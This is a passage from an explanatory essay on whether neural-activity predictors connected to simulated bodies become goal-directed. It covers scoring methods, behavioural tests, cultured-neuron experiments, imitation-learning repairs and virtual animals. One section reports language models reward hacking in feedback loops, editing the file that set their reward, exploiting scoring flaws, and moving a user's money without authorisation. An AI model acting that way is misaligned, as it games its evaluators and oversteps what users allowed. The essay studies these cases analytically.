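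MacDermott and colleagues prove that the goal-directedness score is zero for any outcome that the system's decisions cannot affect. A predictor without a body therefore scores zero for food, walls and its position in a tank. But its forecasts do affect its accuracy, so a good predictor would presumably score well on recordings if accuracy were the chosen outcome. In that sense, before it has a body, it is directed at matching the next recorded activity, though there is no recording to match once it runs freely.

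The choice of outcome also matters because, given a broad enough range of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful, and the same surely applies to measuring a brain model against its own spikes.

Recordings alone are not enough to compute the score for a body's movements, because the method requires running different policies in the environment. Even with a body, the correcting and replaying models would get the same score on undisturbed runs, where they behave the same way. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure holds only for the conditions tested, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from descriptions that just happen to fit.

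The score also depends on how hard the task is. In a grid world with a cliff, an optimal agent scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square long and 18.9 when it was four squares long. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies succeed at it. If a simulated fly's walking controllers would bring it to the food under almost any command, its arrival would be little evidence that the brain model is goal-directed.

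*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and finds problems with attempts to locate goals in a model's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The paper may well be right about the label "goal-directed", but an engineer can still measure whether the body in the current ends up 5 units or half a unit from the target without settling what a goal is.

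| Position | Correcting model without a body | Correcting model with a body | Replaying model with a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Not purposeful | Purposeful | Not purposeful |
| Powers | Has a reference value but controls nothing | Controls its distance from the target | Controls nothing |
| Dispositional view | Goal-directed, given a specified body | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
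| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero for outcomes in the world | High score | Same high score unless something disturbs the run |

Much of the disagreement is over two questions. The first is whether an ability counts before the system has any opportunity to use it, which separates the dispositional view from the cybernetic one. The second is what changes a system has to cope with. The correcting model copes with a change in its position, which is enough for Powers. Kenton and colleagues require a system to cope with a change in the effects of its actions, and the correcting model does not.

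For someone deciding whether to connect a predictor to a robot, the dispositional view is the most useful of these, provided it includes the robot. It focuses on how the predictor's forecasts change with the situation, which researchers can examine in advance. A predictor with no body isn't pursuing food, but it may already contain the responses that would make a particular body pursue it.

### Tests, with and without a body

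Several standard tests distinguish goal-directed behaviour from behaviour that only resembles it. Researchers can run some of these tests on a predictor by changing its inputs and checking its next forecast.

| Test | What a pass rules out | Possible by editing inputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target before the approach | A fixed sequence of movements | Yes, if the model has sensory input |
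| Move the target during the approach | A sequence planned from one look | Yes, one step at a time |
| Block the direct route | A simple pull towards the target | Only the first response to the obstacle |
| Reverse the steering | A fixed link between sensing and acting | Partly, using a scripted history |
| Make the outcome worthless | A habit triggered by the sight of the target | Yes, if the history can include the change |

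The easiest test is to move the target. If researchers change the distance given to the correcting model from 5 units to 6, its next movement increases from 1.0 to 1.2, while the replaying model's movement stays the same. With the zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues, they could shift the stimulus partway through a recording and see whether the predicted activity changes as it would before a turn. But an edited stimulus combined with an unedited neural history may be unlike anything in the training data, so recordings in which the target actually jumped would give a fairer test.

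Whether a model can find a way round an obstacle is harder to test without a body. In 1890 the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings, which press forever against a card covering a magnet, with Romeo, who soon finds a way round the wall between him and Juliet. Like the filings, the correcting model would keep issuing a command to move 0.8 units forward if a wall stopped it 4 units from the target. Editing one input can show whether a predictor forecasts a turn when a wall appears. Testing whether a series of turns would lead round the wall requires a body, or at least a simulation of what the animal would sense after each turn.

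Researchers can test for the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues have in mind by reversing the steering. Without giving the model a body, they could write a history in which every left turn had the visual effect of a right turn, and check whether the forecast commands eventually switch. This works only if the model's history is long enough to contain evidence of the reversal.

The last test comes from research on animal learning. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed less after the experimenters paired that food with illness. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned anything new from pressing it. They must have connected the lever with the food and with its new value to them. Rats with much longer training tend to keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

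To run this test on a predictor, researchers could supply a starting history from an animal after the food had made it ill, and check whether the model forecasts fewer approaches. A drop would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent the food's value or might respond to the neural activity of a sick animal, which moves less whatever is in front of it. Comparing the result with forecasts for a second food that the animal still likes would help separate the two explanations.

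A predictor might pass all of these tests simply because the recorded animals would have passed. Passing would still be useful to know about, because if the predictor's forecasts change as a goal-directed animal's activity would, a suitable body that follows them should behave like a goal-directed animal, at least near the conditions in the recordings. Lifelike movement is much weaker evidence, since a fly body has walked with a worm's nervous system. A failure can also be misleading. Real zebrafish give up when swimming has no effect, so an accurate model of one might stop resisting a push that was too strong or lasted too long.

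### What feedback adds to living neurons

Experiments on neurons in a dish provide the most direct evidence of what a closed loop can add to a neural network. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, which made the hardware for the Doom-playing neurons, described DishBrain, in which a layer of human or mouse neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified version of Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to part of the culture, and activity in other regions moved the paddle. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports a delay of about 5 milliseconds between a spike and the resulting stimulation. On average, a culture played about 69 rallies in a session of up to 20 minutes.

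Kagan and colleagues varied what happened after a miss. In the main condition, a hit brought a brief, predictable stimulus and a miss brought several seconds of unpredictable stimulation. In a second, they replaced the stimulation after a miss with silence. In a third, the cultures still received the ball's position, but missing had no consequence. The cultures did best with the full feedback and worst when missing had no consequence. Kagan and colleagues favour the explanation that neurons change to make their input more predictable.

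*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, describes the result as goal-directed learning. The original paper used stronger language, including the word "sentience" in its title. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and some thirty colleagues argued in a letter in *Neuron* that the experiment didn't support claims of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their terms. The dispute was more about those words than about whether the rallies got longer, and a culture can improve at Pong without being sentient or intelligent.

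Cortical Labs later turned the system into a commercial product, the CL1, which *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) calls the first of its kind on the market. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, used it for a much larger search. Their cultures steered a simulated agent around a 6-by-6 grid to find food. The only sensory signal was whether food smelled strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. A group of central electrodes delivered this signal as a stimulation rate. The agent turned left, turned right or moved forward depending on which outer region had the largest rise in spikes.

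The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and frequency of the pulses, on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. Only 12 combinations produced consistent improvement. Within each trial, the rules for stimulating the culture, reading its activity and giving feedback stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from changes in the cells.

Zhou and colleagues measured learning by how often the action was the correct one for the smell. Chance is 0.33. The top and bottom groups in the table are the best and worst 1 percent of configurations. Each episode lasted 30 steps, with two minutes of rest between episodes.

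| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Bottom 1 percent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Top recordings with actions reassigned | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Fluid without cells | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The controls make it hard to attribute the result to the electronics. Fluid without cells did far worse than chance, and reassigning the outer regions to different actions removed the improvement on average. But the evidence for learning is weaker than the comparison between the top and bottom groups suggests. Zhou and colleagues chose these groups by their performance in the same experiment, so a gap between them was expected. Selection less easily explains improvement over time, but the top group did no better in the fourth episode than in the first, so all of its net gain came in the fifth. Among the top 10 percent, the match rose only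 from 0.35 to 0.42.

The cultures also seem to have learned when to move forward rather than how to steer. When Zhou and colleagues swapped left and right in the recordings and left the forward region alone, the match still rose, from 0.33 to 0.41. They were reanalysing old recordings, so the result does not show what a living culture would do if its steering were reversed during play. Reversing it during play would directly test whether the culture adapts to the effects of its actions.

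Another control would isolate the role of feedback by making it unrelated to the cultures' performance. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which cultured neurons could stop a stimulus by firing in a certain way. In the comparison condition, the stimulus stopped at random, whatever the neurons did. Zhou and colleagues report no such control with living cultures, so their study can't separate the effect of useful feedback from the effect of stimulation itself.

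Results from cultures would not carry over to a frozen predictor, because living neurons change with experience. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using a culture. Researchers can leave its connections alone and train a separate readout, or they can use feedback to make the culture change its own connections. DishBrain and its successor use the second approach. A frozen predictor also receives feedback, but only as new input. Repeated misses would not change its weights, and most existing predictors would retain no record of the misses after a few seconds.

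### Optimisation that appears only in the loop

Language models are a closer comparison here because their weights normally stay fixed during use. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that such a model can still begin to optimise something when the results of its outputs return as input. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a social-media post to make it more engaging than its earlier versions, as judged by another model. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, a model acting as an assistant met simulated errors, such as a payment that failed for lack of funds. It sometimes worked around an error by doing something the user hadn't authorised, such as moving money from another account.

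Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking, and warned that tests with a fixed set of prompts would miss it. Each rewrite was a small change that might look harmless, and the direction of the changes became visible only when each version was the starting point for the next.

Researchers later found more serious examples. In October 2024 Leo McKee-Reid and colleagues let models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview attempt a task repeatedly and reflect on each result. Without further training, the models sometimes found ways to cheat, including editing the file that determined their reward. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks. By then, companies were using reinforcement learning to train models on tasks of this kind, so the behaviour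 may have come from goals acquired in training as well as from feedback during the run.

The early experiments support both sides of the argument about dispositions. The weights did not change, so the ability to push a post towards greater engagement was in the model from the start. But the optimisation took place over many rounds, not within any single response, and it depended on what the judge rewarded. A brain predictor given a long enough history could produce something similar. When swimming has no effect, zebrafish swim harder before they give up, so a predictor that had learned this would issue stronger commands after each failure. Even if all its one-step forecasts were correct, researchers would still need the body and its surroundings to find out what effect the extra effort had.

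## Can training inside the loop repair the model, and whose goals does it then have?

If a predictor behaves badly when it controls a body, its engineers can keep training it with the body attached, so that it learns from situations its own output created. But training needs a standard for what the model should have done in those situations, and the recordings can't supply one because the recorded animal never faced them. The standard has to come from new experiments, an assumption, or a reward that the engineers write.

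### An expert that can't answer

Roboticists often use a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It repeats a cycle:

1. Train the learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and store the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the recordings and train the learner again on everything.

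The earlier imitator made a stable body unstable because it had learned the command u = 0.2x from an expert that almost never left x = 0. With DAgger, the body would drift to, say, x = 1, and the engineers would ask the expert for the right command there. If the expert answered −0.3, the retrained imitator would use u = −0.3x. The deviation would then be multiplied by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 at each step, so the body would be stable. One answer from the expert would be enough to fix the fault, which more undisturbed recordings would not have fixed, however many were added.

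A human driver can watch a video of a car drifting off the road and say how to steer. For a neural-activity predictor, the expert is an animal's brain, which would have to supply the next activity of every recorded neuron after a history that only the simulation produced. Researchers can make selected neurons fire with light, but they can't make two thousand neurons in a living brain reproduce a chosen half-second of activity. The animal would also need to be as hungry or frightened as the model's history implies.

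Virtual reality can recreate the sensory part of the situation. If the simulated fish gets stuck beside a wall, researchers can show the same wall to a real fish in a virtual arena, let it control the scene, and record its brain as it gets away. The fish needs control because it might give up during a fixed replay.

The answers are still imperfect, because the fish's neural history before it meets the wall differs from the model's, and the wall's sudden appearance may startle the fish. If it is a different fish, its neurons also have to be matched to the model's. Park and colleagues describe this matching as a general obstacle, because each experiment samples different neurons, whose responses drift over time.

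Collecting responses from an animal is also slow. In an hour, a model that takes 20 steps a second reaches 72,000 situations, while a fish in ten-second trials can respond to only 360 scenes. Researchers would have to choose those scenes carefully, perhaps picking the ones on which several versions of the predictor disagree most. There appears to be no published example of the full cycle with an animal's brain as the expert.

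### Noise and longer training runs

An approach that takes less computation is to add random noise to the recorded history during training while leaving the target unchanged. The model learns to forecast correctly from a slightly wrong history, as it must when it runs on its own output. But the target is what the brain did after the true history. If the brain would have reacted to the difference, the model learns to ignore a difference it should have responded to.

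Adding noise to the training inputs distorts slow states most. Suppose that a group of neurons keeps 95 percent of its activity from each step to the next, and that the engineers add noise with a tenth of the activity's variance. A model that uses only the latest value then predicts best by keeping 0.95/1.1, or about 86 percent, so activity that takes 13.5 steps to fall by half in the animal takes 4.7 in the model. A model with a longer history can average out some of the noise, but it is still biased towards letting activity fade too quickly, and a drive like hunger depends on activity that persists.

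Researchers can avoid this fault by disturbing the animal instead of the data, for example with small pushes to the stripes in a working loop. The recorded corrections are then real. This requires new experiments, though, and small pushes show only how the animal behaves close to its usual path.

Another option is multi-step training, in which the model runs on its own output for several steps and engineers penalise the whole run for departing from the recording. If the model draws its outputs at random, this can train it to ignore its own past output. Suppose that, in the recordings, certain neurons burst half the time, and that a burst always starts a hunt and nothing else does. During training, the model draws "burst" or "no burst" at random, and its next forecast is compared with the recording. The recorded fish hunted half the time regardless of what the model drew, so the model minimises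 its penalty by forecasting a hunt with probability 0.5 after either draw, and it loses the link between the burst and the hunt. Ferenc Huszár pointed out this kind of flaw in 2015 in a related method called scheduled sampling.

The sensory input in these runs also comes from the recording, so the model never learns from the input its own mistakes would have produced. Training on that input requires including a body and an environment in the loop.

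### A model that has to behave

Park and colleagues' central demand is that a model of the brain must both predict recordings well and produce meaningful behaviour in a closed loop when connected to a body and a realistic environment. They call such a model neurocybernetic and propose to build it in three stages.

In the first stage, engineers train a large predictive network to fill in hidden parts of the recorded sensory input, behaviour and neural activity. In the second stage, a more structured student model learns to match this network's outputs and internal activity, a process called knowledge distillation. The student has an explicit internal state that changes according to learned rules that researchers can study. It also interacts with an environment in real time and learns to meet control objectives while the recordings continue to constrain it. In the third stage, a second distillation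 adds biological structure, such as separate brain regions or cell types.

Training for the second stage mixes open and closed loops. The engineers first train parts of the model on recordings alone, then gradually introduce episodes in which it controls a body under safety constraints. Finally, they train on recordings and episodes together, and may penalise the model if its closed-loop behaviour differs too much from the recorded behaviour.

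Park and colleagues argue that neither training on recordings nor training by acting is enough alone. Training only on recordings leads to covariate shift. A model trained only by acting learns slowly and sometimes unstably, and it usually doesn't behave like an animal, because researchers don't know what the animal is trying to achieve. They write that bodily needs, social motives and evolved strategies are "difficult to specify a priori".

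This admission creates a problem for their second stage, where the model has to learn to meet control objectives. If nobody can write down the animal's objectives, the engineers have to use a simpler substitute or infer the objectives from data.

The proposal does suggest where the model might represent a drive. Park and colleagues list satiation among the conditions that change how neural activity unfolds, and they want the model to have a slowly changing variable that selects which rules the activity follows. Ayesha Vermani and colleagues found that a two-dimensional variable of this kind captured differences between animals and tasks in recordings of monkeys reaching. But if a model learns such a variable from data alone, its dimensions may not correspond to hunger or to anything else a scientist would recognise.

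### How a reward can replace a preference

Park and colleagues don't give a formula for the joint training, but a simple version would minimise

prediction loss − λ × reward

where λ sets how much the reward counts. A reward for staying upright or avoiding walls could make a clumsy simulated animal much more robust. It also gives the model something to achieve that didn't come from the recordings.

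Consider an animal that chose food A over food B in 80 percent of its recorded choices. The engineers want the simulated animal to get enough energy, and B has more calories, so they give a reward of 1 for choosing B and 0 for choosing A. If p is the model's probability of choosing A, training minimises

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p) − λ(1 − p)

| λ | Model's chance of choosing A | Added prediction loss per choice, in nats |
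|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 15% | 1.04 |

The preference reverses when λ passes 1.2, but nothing in the model marks the reversal, and the average prediction score may hardly change. If the animal makes one choice a minute, the reversal at λ = 2 adds about 0.007 nats a second to the loss. Overestimating the rate of a single neuron by a tenth adds four times as much, if the neuron fires 0.3 spikes per bin as in the earlier example. The prediction loss on the recordings would counteract the reward more strongly if the choice affected the activity of hundreds of neurons, because the model would then have to mispredict all of them.

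A small λ preserves a preference only in situations where the recordings show it. If no recorded animal was ever stuck in a corner, the prediction loss is the same whatever the model does there. Any λ above zero then pushes the model toward the behaviour with the highest reward, though what it learned from similar situations can also affect what it does. Engineers add closed-loop training to handle these unrecorded situations.

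A reward unrelated to food distorts the recorded drives less. A penalty for falling over would not change the choice between foods A and B unless one of them were on a slope. Engineers who want to preserve the recorded drives therefore have good reason to reward only basic competence. But even a penalty for effort can change how far a hungry animal will go for a meal.

### Where three virtual animals got their goals

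Keller and colleagues' virtual zebrafish learned entirely from a reward called 3M-Progress (model-memory-mismatch progress). The reward uses two networks that each predict what the fish will sense after a given movement. One, the memory, learned in water where swimming moved the fish, and then stopped learning. The other keeps learning in the current setup, where the fish's head is fixed and stripes drift past no matter what it does.

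When the fish swims, the memory predicts that the stripes will respond and the newer network predicts that they won't. When the fish rests, their predictions are largely the same. The reward is |ε̂ − ε|, where ε is the current difference between the two predictions and ε̂ is its running average, and a separate penalty discourages effort. A fish that always swims or always rests soon earns almost no reward because ε stays close to its average, so the fish earns the most by switching between swimming and resting.

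The trained fish settled into a stable alternation between swimming and passivity within 10 million training steps. Keller and colleagues compared it with fish whose built-in incentives instead rewarded surprise, novelty, disagreement among several forecasting networks, or progress in learning to forecast. Each of these fish tried various strategies during training but ended up either always active or always passive.

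Keller and colleagues then compared the network with Mu and colleagues' whole-brain recordings of real fish giving up. They matched each recorded neuron or astrocyte with the one artificial unit whose activity correlated best with it. The 3M-Progress fish accounted for nearly all the explainable variation and did better than every alternative.

That result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the comparison used activity averaged around the moments of switching, when real fish are almost identical to one another. There may be only a few shapes of activity to match, such as a brief burst and a slow build-up, and a network that switches states could easily contain units with both. A fish that never switches is at a disadvantage in this comparison. The comparison supports the idea that fish track a mismatch between expected and actual feedback, but it is weak evidence that a fish's brain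 calculates this particular reward.

The goal came from the designers, who chose the absolute value in the formula to encourage repeated switching. They also built the memory by training a swimmer with a separate reward for reaching a target ahead of it and then resting. *Embodied AI*, Schrafft's article for Brown University, quotes co-author Leo Kozachkov as saying that the model pursued an autonomous goal "without any previous training", which doesn't fit this account. Keller and colleagues argue that the swimmer's reward makes no difference because only its experience of movement and vision enters the memory. They are right that the reward itself is left out, but it shaped that experience by making the swimmer swim to a target and stop.

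Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, extended the approach to a simulated fruit fly and compared 20 built-in incentives, but not 3M-Progress. Ten times a second, the network chose one of seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The leg movements came from recordings of real flies, so the incentive can't be judged by how realistic the gait looks.

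The researchers tested the trained networks on a virtual treadmill ball, in the dark and without smells, to match an experiment on nine real flies. In the real flies, activity in a small brain region weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later. Nine of the 20 incentives produced simulated flies that never turned or turned only one way.

The best match came from DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It gives the agent a number at the start of each run and rewards it when a second network can predict the number from what the agent senses, so the agent learns a different behavior for each number.

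| | Real flies | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| Future turn decoded from internal activity | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Future turn decoded from current movement | 60.5% | 74.7% |
| Spread of left-right bias between individuals (standard deviation of the log ratio) | 1.90 | 2.27 |

Kutscher and colleagues suggest that individual flies may have different fixed habits because a population with varied habits explores more. But part of the match has simpler explanations. The raw signals from the simulated fly's joints and body predicted its turns 79.1 percent of the time, so the network's internal activity added little. Strong individual habits can also raise the scores. One real fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right, and the researchers pooled all the turns. A decoder that could only identify the fly could reach about 63 percent by guessing the side that each fly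 favoured more than the group did. Some of the flies' bias may come from how the experimenters mounted them on the ball. Each incentive also had only one training run, so luck may have affected the ranking.

As with the zebrafish, people wrote the goals, but the researchers used the fly recordings to pick one incentive out of 20. With enough candidates, this kind of selection becomes a crude way of inferring a goal from data.

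The virtual rat has a different kind of goal, which is to move like a real rat. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to control a simulated rat's body and rewarded it according to how closely the body followed a real rat's movements. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which continues this work, explains that they needed a simulation because researchers can film an animal's movements but can't directly measure the forces at its joints while it moves freely. The network received the real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds and the simulated body's current state, and set the forces at 38 joints.

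Aldarondo and colleagues then compared the network with recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any measured feature of the movement did. They later found that a software error had excluded many usable neurons. Their *Author Correction* (2025) reports the same conclusions after the number of neurons rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in motor cortex.

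The virtual rat's goal is to be where the real rat was a moment later. If the real rat walked to a water spout because it was thirsty, the virtual rat follows the same path without any thirst. The network has learned how to carry out movements, but the recording still determines which ones it makes. Small errors in the virtual rat's position added up, so the researchers reset the simulation when it strayed too far from the real rat's path.

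### Inferring the animal's objective

In principle, researchers could avoid inventing a reward by estimating the animal's own. One method that Park and colleagues cite is inverse rational control, which Minhae Kwon and colleagues described in 2020. It assumes the animal acts sensibly given its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. Researchers then search for the combination of beliefs and costs that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

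Several combinations can fit equally well. Suppose that a fish at distance e from its preferred place chooses a movement m that minimises

q(e − bm)² + rm²

Here q is how much the fish cares about its position, r is how much it cares about avoiding effort, and b is how far it believes each unit of effort will carry it. If the recorded fish always corrects a fifth of the distance, then m = 0.2e. A fish with correct beliefs (b = 1) does this if it weights effort four times as heavily as distance (r = 4q). A fish that believes its swimming is half as effective as it really is (b = 0.5) does the same if r = 2.25q, so it cares considerably more about its position, relative to effort, than the first fish does.

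Doubling the penalty on effort would barely distinguish the two fish, since the one with correct beliefs would correct 11.1 percent of the distance and the mistaken one 10.5 percent. If both fish instead had enough practice to learn the true effect of swimming, the first would still correct 20 percent, while the mistaken fish would increase its correction to 31 percent. Multiplying both q and r by ten would not change the corrections in either case, so researchers can infer only the ratio of q to r from this kind of behaviour.

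Objectives that fit the same behavior can also reward different outcomes. If food was always at the end of a corridor, a mouse's recorded runs fit both the goal of reaching food and the goal of reaching the end. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial agent trained in a video game where a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

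Neural recordings can help if they include regions that represent the goal, so Park and colleagues recommend including those regions. They also think experiments that actively change the situation are necessary. Even then, they expect several explanations may remain. An engineer who turns one of these explanations into a reward makes a choice the data did not settle, and closed-loop training will then strengthen the chosen objective.

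### Checking that a recorded drive has survived

A simulated animal that moves smoothly and stays well fed may have kept its recorded hunger drive or may simply have learned to collect a reward. Researchers can distinguish these by checking whether hunger still affects its behavior. In the earlier example, hungry animals approached food with probability 0.8 and sated ones with probability 0.3. If engineers add a reward of 1 for every approach and set λ to 5, the same calculation as for the two foods raises these probabilities to 0.97 and 0.87. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10. The trained model gets more food than before, but hunger now has little effect on whether it approaches food.

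Researchers should therefore start the model from recorded histories of hungry and sated animals, and compare the gap between the two before and after closed-loop training. They should also repeat the prediction test on new recordings and score neurons known to carry the drive separately, since the average over all neurons can hide a drop in their score. Gradually increasing λ from zero would show where the gap begins to close.

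Researchers can use a control model to find out how much of the behaviour comes from the reward. They would train a second network with the same body and reward, but on recordings with the hungry and sated sessions shuffled. If the second network looks for food the same way as the original, the recorded drive probably contributed little.

A better experiment would use two groups of animals, one that prefers food A and one that has learned to prefer food B. The engineers would train one predictor on each group's recordings, then give both the same closed-loop training. If both predictors end up choosing the food that the reward favours, the reward has replaced the recorded preferences. If each still chooses the food its own animals preferred, including in places that neither the recordings nor the closed-loop training covered, at least that preference has survived.

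The drive should also still affect behavior in the model after closed-loop training. If a predictor's recordings included the AgRP neurons that drive eating, researchers could raise those neurons' activity in the trained model and see whether a sated simulated mouse starts looking for food, as a real one does. If the simulated mouse did so before the training but no longer does, hunger has stopped controlling its behavior, even though the model may still forecast hunger correctly.
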